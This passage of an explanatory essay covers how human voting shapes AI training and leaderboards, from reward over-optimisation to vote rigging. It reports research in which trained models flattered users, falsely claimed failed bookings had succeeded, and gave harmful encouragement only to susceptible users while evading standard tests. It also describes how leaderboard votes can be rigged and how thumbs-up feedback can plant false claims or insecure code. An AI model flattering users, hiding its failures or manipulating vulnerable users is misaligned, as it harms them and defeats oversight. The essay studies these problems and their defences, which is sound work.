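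In a newer experiment, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*) used a judge with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the peak true reward each time. The peak grew very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. On that curve, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 adds about 88% as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

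They also proved an upper limit for a simplified setting. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is how much answers vary in quality and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that suit a given question. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, so with few comparisons there is nothing to gain from moving the model further. Ten times as many comparisons justify a KL divergence only about 2.3 higher. As in the 2022 experiment, no people voted, so the results don't include voter bias.

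Training directly on pairs of answers, without a separate reward model, has the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar curve for these methods.

### What wins votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena's votes come from people, so they can reveal what voters reward besides substance. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the site's researchers added features of writing style to the Bradley–Terry model. With length as the only feature, the formula becomes

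$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r_i - r_j + \gamma z))}$$

where $z$ is the difference in length between the two answers and $\gamma$ is the effect of length on votes. The regression estimates $\gamma$ and the models' scores together, so a model no longer gets credit for wins that the formula attributes to length. The researchers divided each difference by the two answers' combined length. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) therefore count as nearly equal, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens count as very different.

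Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit of $z$ is a standard deviation, as is usual, an answer longer by that amount than an equally good rival wins about 56% of the time. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

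Tone also affects votes. In 2025 Arena, which runs the site, extended the analysis to emojis and to how positive each answer sounded. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones slightly more often than not, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes another voting leaderboard, which corrects for length, formatting and how long an answer took to load.

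These corrections can go too far. A longer answer may be longer because it explains its reasoning, and a cheerful one may also be more helpful. LMSYS and Arena both acknowledge that their analyses are observational and can't separate such cases from those where style alone won votes. In the brightness example, removing all credit for brightness would penalise a sheep of brightness 3 for what made it good. An experiment could isolate the effect of length by showing voters the same content at different lengths.

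### Agreeing with the voter

Flattery is harder to correct for than length, because agreeing with someone is often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to check whether people in three preference datasets preferred answers that agreed with the user's claims. The datasets were Chatbot Arena; HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of crowdworkers' choices; and Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries.

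| Collection | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The overall preference for agreement was weak, and much of it involved true claims. But when users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points, while Community Alignment's annotators favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3 points. The bias therefore depends heavily on who votes, what they vote on, and what instructions they are given.

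Even a weak bias can have a large effect once training amplifies it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised form of RLHF in which a number $\beta$ (unrelated to the one in Gao's formula) sets how hard training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose a model initially agrees with a user's false belief in 20% of its answers, and voters prefer an agreeing answer to a correction 55% of the time. If all agreeing answers earn one reward and all corrections another, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $(55/45)^\beta$.

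| Training pressure $\beta$ | Answers that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 93% |

The voters' preference for flattery does not change throughout this table. Training amplifies good judgement in the same way. If 55% of voters preferred the correction, a pressure of 20 would reduce agreement to less than 1%.

Shapira and colleagues tested the direction of this effect with publicly available reward models. For each question containing a user's mistake, they compared the rewards for 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on about 30% to 40% of the questions. On those questions, picking the highest-reward answer from a larger set made the model agree with the mistake more often, while on the others it made the model agree less often.

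### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to reduce the harm. It began restoring the previous version the next day and finished about 24 hours later.

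OpenAI published two accounts within a week of the release. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback" and didn't fully consider how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a regular part of training.

OpenAI's second and more detailed account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), lists several changes in the update, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company adds that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and "likely" amplified the shift.

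OpenAI therefore treats the votes as one probable contributor among several. Neither account gives the weight of the ratings in training or describes what the update would have been like without them. The case is good evidence that adding votes to a reward can help make a model flatter users, but it doesn't show that votes alone would have done so.

OpenAI's pre-release testing missed the problem partly because it didn't include a test for sycophancy. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because of the positive user results, a decision it later called wrong.

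The user trial was also a poor check for flattery. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, the same bias will enter the training and then make the trial look like a success.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release even when user trials look good, and give more weight to experts' impressions and users' long-term satisfaction. It also planned an optional early testing phase.

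Its plans for more personalisation may work against these changes. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching profile of the user before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points across 14 models.

### Different answers for susceptible users

Personal information can also help a model find the users whose votes are easiest to win. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3, a small open model of that year, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). They ran several rounds of Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, collecting new feedback each time.

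In one setting, the booking tool failed when the model tried to book a trip for the user. Users couldn't see the failure and gave poor ratings when the model admitted it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to discourage the user from travelling. In another setting, simulated therapy clients wanted approval for drug use, violence or theft, and the model learned to encourage them.

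The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy clients susceptible, meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these clients from their background descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. This earns the most approval because each group gets the answer it rewards.

Such behaviour is easy to miss. If 2% of conversations are harmful, a random check of 100 conversations has about a 13% chance of finding none ($0.98^{100}$). Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language also found little or no difference between the trained models and the original.

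Other language models simulated the users, and the researchers chose situations where they expected trouble. The experiment therefore shows that training can produce this behaviour, but not how often it does so in real products. The conditions are plausible, though, since a company with hundreds of millions of users could easily have some who reward bad advice.

### Do the remedies work?

The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked much like stopping the training early. It didn't increase the true reward at a given distance from the starting model, measured by KL divergence, though the researchers warn that other settings might give different results. Stopping early is useful if the developer knows when to stop. In the brightness example, the right point is 3, but finding it requires some measure of quality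 other than the score.

Fresh votes on new answers work better against reward-model error. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of training with small models and a simulated judge, collecting new comparisons each round. After one round, optimising the model hard enough made its true score negative. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive, although some over-optimisation remained and improvement slowed after the third round.

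The best results came from training the reward model on the votes from every round and restarting the language model from its original version each time. When the researchers continued from the previous round's model instead, it often failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation. Keeping old votes makes sense here because the simulated judge's taste never changed. When tastes do change, old votes mislead and the remedy is to discard them. A developer who sees a model getting worse should therefore find out whether the cause is over-optimisation or changing tastes before discarding any data.

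Combining several reward models had mixed results. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging those from successive rounds was no better than using the latest one. With 160 million parameters, averaging or taking the lowest of their scores came close to the best method by the fourth round. But reward models trained on the same people's votes will probably share those people's biases, so a flattering answer could get a high score from all of them.

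Developers can counter voter bias by subtracting a penalty for the unwanted trait. Shapira and colleagues worked out the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing agreement with false beliefs, but they haven't tested it in a full training run. The penalty needs a reliable way to detect such agreement, and the model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Penalising one trait can also leave the underlying problem in place. In the 2024 experiments on direct training, a correction for length didn't reduce over-optimisation and might have made it worse.

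Filtering had a similar weakness in Williams and colleagues' experiments. When another AI model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about its success but more often steered users away from booking. Adding ordinary safety examples hardly helped, even when they made up three quarters of the data, though it improved the models' scores on standard safety tests.

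Changing who votes may be more promising. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest recruiting more representative groups of annotators, who may be less inclined to reward misplaced agreement. Shapira and colleagues suspect that people reward agreement more often when they rate answers to their own questions, as on Chatbot Arena, because they may share the mistake that the answer agrees with. If so, having other people rate the answers should make the trained model less sycophantic, but this is still a conjecture.

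Expert review and independent tests are the most direct remedies because they can reveal a fault that voters like. OpenAI's testers noticed something wrong before the release, even though the votes were favourable. But experts can read only a small sample of answers, and a test can find a fault only if it covers the situations where the fault appears. Williams and colleagues recommend examining conversations like those used in training, because general tests missed the targeted behaviour.

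### Which remedies did the artworks have?

In Galápagos and Electric Sheep, people voted on each new generation directly, so there was no reward model that could be wrong about unfamiliar animations. In Electric Sheep, for example, an extremely bright animation could win votes only if viewers pressed the key for it.

Voter bias remained, and breeding could amplify it. Sheep inherited brightness and speed from their parents, so even a slight preference for these traits could make sheep brighter and faster over many generations. This process would produce the "Las Vegas Effect". Whether it is over-optimisation depends on whether viewers still enjoyed the flashy sheep after watching them for an evening, which the votes didn't measure.

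Both works also had ways to undo the effects of selection. "Start Over" in Galápagos and the restarts of Electric Sheep resembled Wolf and colleagues' return to the original model, except that the artworks apparently made no further use of the old votes. The "Previous" sensor let visitors do roughly what OpenAI did when it restored the earlier GPT-4o. (These parallels are inferences, and Draves restarted the flock because of changes to the software, not because the sheep had become too flashy.)

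Draves was the expert reviewer for Electric Sheep. He could delete any sheep, but he mostly left the flock alone and used his own judgement for the gallery works. Neither artwork is known to have had a test of quality separate from its votes. A simple test would have been to let people watch a sheep for a week, then ask whether they wanted to keep it.

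## What happens when people game the vote?

Gaming a vote is deliberate, whereas sincere voters can reward a flashy sheep by mistake. In repeat voting, one person casts many votes. In strategic voting, a person misreports a preference to get a result they like better. People who supply the candidates may use entrant tactics, designing or selecting entries to win votes without making them better.

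Repeat voting and dishonest voting need different defences. Limiting everyone to one vote stops repeat voting but doesn't stop people from lying about what they prefer. A voting rule under which lying never benefits the voter can still fail if one person has a hundred accounts.

### Sixty extra votes

Suppose thirty sheep have 20 votes each and the server picks a parent with probability proportional to its votes. Each sheep has a 3.3% chance (20 of 600 votes). If one viewer gives a favourite 60 extra votes, its chance rises to 12.1% (80 of 660). Over thirty births, about an average sheep's lifetime in 2003, the server would pick it as a first parent 3.6 times on average instead of once.

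The same 60 votes matter much less when more people vote:

| Honest votes per sheep | Chance before | Chance after 60 extra votes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3% | 51.7% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 12.1% |
| 200 | 3.3% | 4.3% |
| 2,000 | 3.3% | 3.4% |

Votes against rivals would help the favourite less. If the server subtracts them, 60 down votes could cancel all the votes of three other sheep, but would raise the favourite's chance only to 20 in 540, or 3.7%.

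Electric Sheep had little protection against repeat voting in 2003. Users were anonymous, and Draves mentions no limit on votes. The code was open source, so anyone could see how voting worked. Administrators could block an internet address, but this might also shut out honest users on the same university network.

Draves describes no vote rigging in the 2003 paper or in his discussion of the popular vote in the 2012 Reality Sandwich interview. This is weak evidence that it never happened, because a server that can't tell users apart can't easily detect rigging. Some repeat votes would also have been sincere, since a viewer who sees the same sheep on fifty evenings may press the up arrow each time because they like it.

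Designers probably had the strongest motive to game the vote, since they could watch their sheep's ratings. By 2012 people could share sheep on Facebook and Twitter, so a designer with many followers might have won extra votes without breaking any rule. Draves told Reality Sandwich that visual styles spread through the flock like fashions. He said a mutation or a human design does something new, "and then it's everywhere". Breeding alone could cause this, but so could designers copying whatever was winning. Copying becomes gaming only when a designer knows the style will win votes but soon bore people.

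### When lying pays

Strategic voting doesn't require any extra votes. In the earlier example with ten voters, C won the Borda count by 14 points to 12, although six people liked A best. If three of those six rank C last instead of second, C loses three points to B, and A wins by 12 points to 11. The same three people would also make A win under a reward model fitted to evenly sampled pairs if they falsely claimed to prefer B to C.

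Changing the voting rule can't fully solve this problem. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved this in the 1970s for rules that always pick one winner without using chance, when at least three candidates can win and voters may hold any ranking. Under any such rule, some voter can sometimes get a preferred result by lying about their ranking, unless one voter is a dictator, whose favourite among the possible winners always wins.

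Voters have no reason to lie in a single majority vote between two candidates, such as one side-by-side comparison. They do have a reason when a reward model combines many of these comparisons into one ranking.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to either artwork, because Electric Sheep used chance and Galápagos could keep several winners. If every Electric Sheep viewer had one vote, a simple lottery would amount to drawing a viewer at random and breeding from that person's favourite. In a single draw, nobody could gain by voting for a sheep other than their favourite. If viewers could vote repeatedly, though, each extra vote would count as much as the first.

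Galápagos had the opposite strengths. Extra votes for a creature in the same round were useless, because one supporter was enough to save it. But a visitor could gain by hiding a preference. If a friend was already standing in front of their shared favourite, the visitor could choose another creature and keep both. (These comparisons are inferences from the rules, not reports of what people did.)

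Averaging scores rewards exaggeration. Suppose five people name their ideal brightness for a sheep as 4, 5, 5, 6 and 8, and the server uses the average, 5.6. If the person who wants 8 says 10 instead, the average rises to 6, closer to what they want. The median, or middle value, stays at 5 either way. If everyone only wants the result to be as close as possible to their own ideal, nobody can gain by lying when the server uses the median.

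### Can RLHF remove the incentive?

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies annotators who care about how the trained model will behave. A method is strategyproof if no annotator can gain by misreporting their preferences. The paper proves that two existing methods for combining different people's preferences are not strategyproof.

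In one example, two annotators, here called Ana and Ben, judge two possible answers. The method picks the answer that satisfies them more on average.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's true satisfaction | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Ben's true satisfaction | 0.50 | 0 |
| True average | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| Ana's false report | 0 | 0.75 |
| Average using Ana's false report | 0.25 | 0.375 |

Answer 1 has a feature that Ben likes and Ana doesn't care about. Ana gets Answer 2 by pretending to dislike that feature. Her satisfaction rises from 0.50 to 0.75, while Ben's falls from 0.50 to 0. In a worse case, Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a single strategic annotator can bring the whole group's average satisfaction close to zero.

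Making RLHF fully strategyproof can also produce a much worse model. With $k$ annotators, any strategyproof method can do $k$ times worse than the best possible model, so ten annotators could get only a tenth of the achievable satisfaction. The proof uses a result related to Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem. A strategyproof method has to follow one annotator or choose between two fixed options, and in the worst case either would serve the group badly.

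The researchers therefore propose a compromise based on medians. Their method estimates how much each annotator values every feature of an answer, then takes the median value for each feature. To allow for uncertainty, it judges each possible model on the least favourable plausible estimates. The most anyone can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ is the number of comparisons per annotator, so four times as many comparisons halve this limit.

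Even if everyone is honest, the method may fall short of the best model by an amount that grows with

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

leaving out constants, smaller factors and how well the comparisons cover the possible answers. More annotators reduce the first part but increase the second, so doubling their number requires four times as many comparisons from each to keep the second part steady.

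These guarantees assume that each person's satisfaction is a weighted sum of features, and that a model can vary each feature independently. In real answers, features often can't be varied independently, since adding detail usually makes an answer longer. The method also requires knowing which comparisons came from the same person, so it would not work with anonymous votes.

### Rigging Chatbot Arena

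Voters may be able to favour a model on Chatbot Arena even though the models are anonymous. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reports that simple statistics about an answer's wording can identify a particular model more than 95% of the time. The researchers then simulated false votes using the site's past records, without changing the live leaderboard.

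| Starting place | Model's existing votes | Change | False votes needed | Battles needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 14,514 | Down 1 | 557 | 35,000 |
| 3rd | 77,509 | Down 1 | 3,125 | 196,000 |
| 4th | 19,307 | Down 1 | 163 | 10,000 |
| 5th | 47,703 | Up 4 | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th | 2,443 | Up 4 | 381 | 24,000 |

The researchers say that moving a model one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes, but this is true of only six of the eight one-place moves they list among the top five. Models with few votes are easier to move, much as sheep are when few people vote. The gap between neighbouring scores probably matters too, which would explain why the fourth-placed model fell after only 163 false votes.

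An attacker has to go through many battles to cast each false vote for a favoured model, because the site picks the models and the favoured one rarely appears. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) found that votes in battles between other models can help too. Bradley–Terry scores depend on one another, so if the model just above the favourite loses enough battles, the favourite can pass it without winning any more votes.

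In simulations by Min and colleagues, adding 20,000 manipulated battles to about 1.7 million past votes raised a model by about ten places on average. Voting falsely only in the favoured model's own battles raised it by about four places. Another 100,000 honest votes reduced the gain by only about one place. They say that hundreds of false votes can be enough to improve a ranking, but these larger gains took thousands.

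Both teams warned Chatbot Arena's developers in 2024. In January 2025 the developers knew of no attempts to rig the rankings. They already had bot detection and rate limits, and were adding logins and more bot checks.

### Entering many models and publishing one

A company can also gain an advantage without casting false votes. Suppose it enters 27 identical copies of a model, and random differences between voters give each measured score a standard error of 10 points. The highest of the 27 scores will be about 20 points too high on average. If the company can publish that score and hide the others, readers will think the model is better than it is.

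*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. Companies could withdraw variants without publishing their scores. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

They also entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

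LMArena's operators disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They pointed out that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so there was no evidence of a real difference. This is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that publishes only the higher score benefits from chance error.

LMArena had a stronger case about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues give two inconsistent figures for their simulation, about 100 points from testing ten variants and about 50 from testing twenty. LMArena replied that such figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. It estimated an advantage of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new votes arrive.

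Fresh votes should remove an advantage due to luck, but not one due to pleasing voters. In a statement reported by The Decoder, LMArena called it "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences. That is reasonable if voters reward useful answers, but less so if the winning variant is just longer or more flattering.

The version of Llama 4 that Meta entered on LMArena differed from the one it released to the public. In April 2025 LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the entry's battles and added the public version to the site.

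Companies may also train on the site's data. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model with different shares of Chatbot Arena data. As the share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate against a rival rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on questions from the site, while its score on a general knowledge test fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena objected that an AI judge had decided the wins on a fixed set of 500 questions, so the result doesn't show how much the model would gain with human voters. But it suggests that training on the site's data can help a model with the site's questions without making it more knowledgeable.

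The site has since tightened its rules. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy updated in April 2026, still lets companies test several unreleased variants and see the results privately. When a company releases one of these models, the model's score stays preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Companies that publish a score shortly before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one they will release. Arena also lists the models it has retired. Singh and colleagues had wanted Arena to do more, including publish every score and strictly limit private tests, perhaps to three variants at a time.

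### False feedback that reaches every user

Rigging a leaderboard changes what people believe about a model, but gaming the feedback used in training can change the model itself. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one ordinary user could do this with only questions and thumbs-up or thumbs-down votes. The user gets the model to make a false statement some of the time, then rewards it when it does, so in effect the same person both designs the candidate and votes for it.

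The researchers simulated vote manipulation with small open models and 2,000 training examples, 200 of them malicious. One false claim was that an invented animal called a "wag" exists. Before training, the model chose the false answer to multiple-choice questions about invented things 5% of the time. After training, it did so 51% or 65% of the time, depending on how the malicious user had worded the requests. Its score on a general test hardly changed, so a routine check would probably have missed the problem.

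The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. At that scale, its answers reverted to what they had been before the training. Even with 5,000 malicious examples out of 10,000, only 16% of its answers contained the false claim. It was easier to make the model write insecure code. After training with 200 malicious examples, 60% of its solutions to open-ended programming tasks contained the flaw. The researchers suggest it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to teach it a new fact.

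Honest votes gave little protection in a test with false financial news. After training on 100 malicious examples mixed with 10,000 honest ones, the model chose the false answer 73% of the time, up from 34% before training. In Electric Sheep, every honest vote would have diluted the 60 extra votes because all the sheep competed in the same lottery. But a vote on a recipe or a poem doesn't correct a false claim about the stock market. A company with millions of votes could therefore have very few on an obscure subject.

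Hillel and colleagues didn't test a commercial product, and companies may filter feedback in ways that outsiders can't see. The result also depends on the training method. With direct preference optimisation, the reported effect was only 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones.

### What defences cost honest voters

Identity checks and rate limits work best together. Suppose an attacker needs 206,000 battles, as in the simulation that moved the fifth-placed model to the top. The cost of accounts depends on both defences:

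| | Free accounts | Accounts that cost $5 each |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on battles | $0 | $5 |
| 100 battles per account | $0 | $10,300 |

Honest voters give up some privacy when a site makes them log in. Those who refuse can no longer vote, and others may ask different questions once they are no longer anonymous, so an identity check can itself change the electorate. Rate limits mostly affect enthusiasts. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* suggests that a site could set the limit at the median user's activity, but up to half of its honest users would then reach it.

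The same researchers propose ignoring or giving less weight to questions that people have asked before. They estimate this would cost an attacker about $2.20 per battle. It could also affect many honest voters. When Singh and colleagues removed exact and near duplicates from a sample of Chatbot Arena questions, the sample shrank by about 20%.

Anomaly detection looks for people whose votes differ from everyone else's. With the threshold used in the simulations, the system would wrongly flag about 1% of honest users, even if they all had the same taste. People with unusual tastes would be at greater risk, since someone who sincerely prefers blunt answers may look like an attacker if most users like cheerful ones. A careful attacker can avoid suspicion by following the public rankings in battles they aren't trying to rig. The site could catch more of these attackers by publishing slightly wrong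 rankings, but this would mislead other readers too.

Min and colleagues also tried filtering out unlikely votes. If past results gave one model more than a 70% chance of winning, the filter ignored votes for its opponent. The most effective attacks still raised a model by six or seven places. The filter would also distort honest results. If 75% of voters prefer one model and 25% prefer the other, it discards every minority vote and makes the result look unanimous.

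Medians and other robust averages limit the effect of one extreme score, but they can also leave a strong minority with no effect. If three people want a brightness of 4 and two want 10, the median is 4, as if those two had never voted. Even when everyone votes honestly, a median needs about 57% more scores than a mean to be equally precise, if there are many scores and they follow a normal curve. A median also can't stop someone who controls more than half of the votes.

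Collecting more votes from honest users makes rigging harder without treating anyone as a suspect. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of its ordinary chats into battles between two random models, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. These votes have counted since May and have noticeably increased the daily total, but people who came to talk to one model are sometimes asked to judge two others. In June, Arena also launched a separate leaderboard for AI agents that uses signs such as file downloads and repeated attempts, rather than votes alone. These signs are harder to fake with a single click, though a determined attacker could still imitate them.

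Electric Sheep could have accepted votes only from randomly invited installations, like the survey suggested earlier for viewers who never vote. Suppose there are 10,000 installations and one person controls 50 of them. If only 2% of the honest users choose to vote, that person's 50 votes make up about 20% of the total. If the server instead invites 100 installations at random and half of the invited honest users reply, the same person would supply about 1% of the votes on average. However, most people who wanted to vote that day wouldn't be able to.
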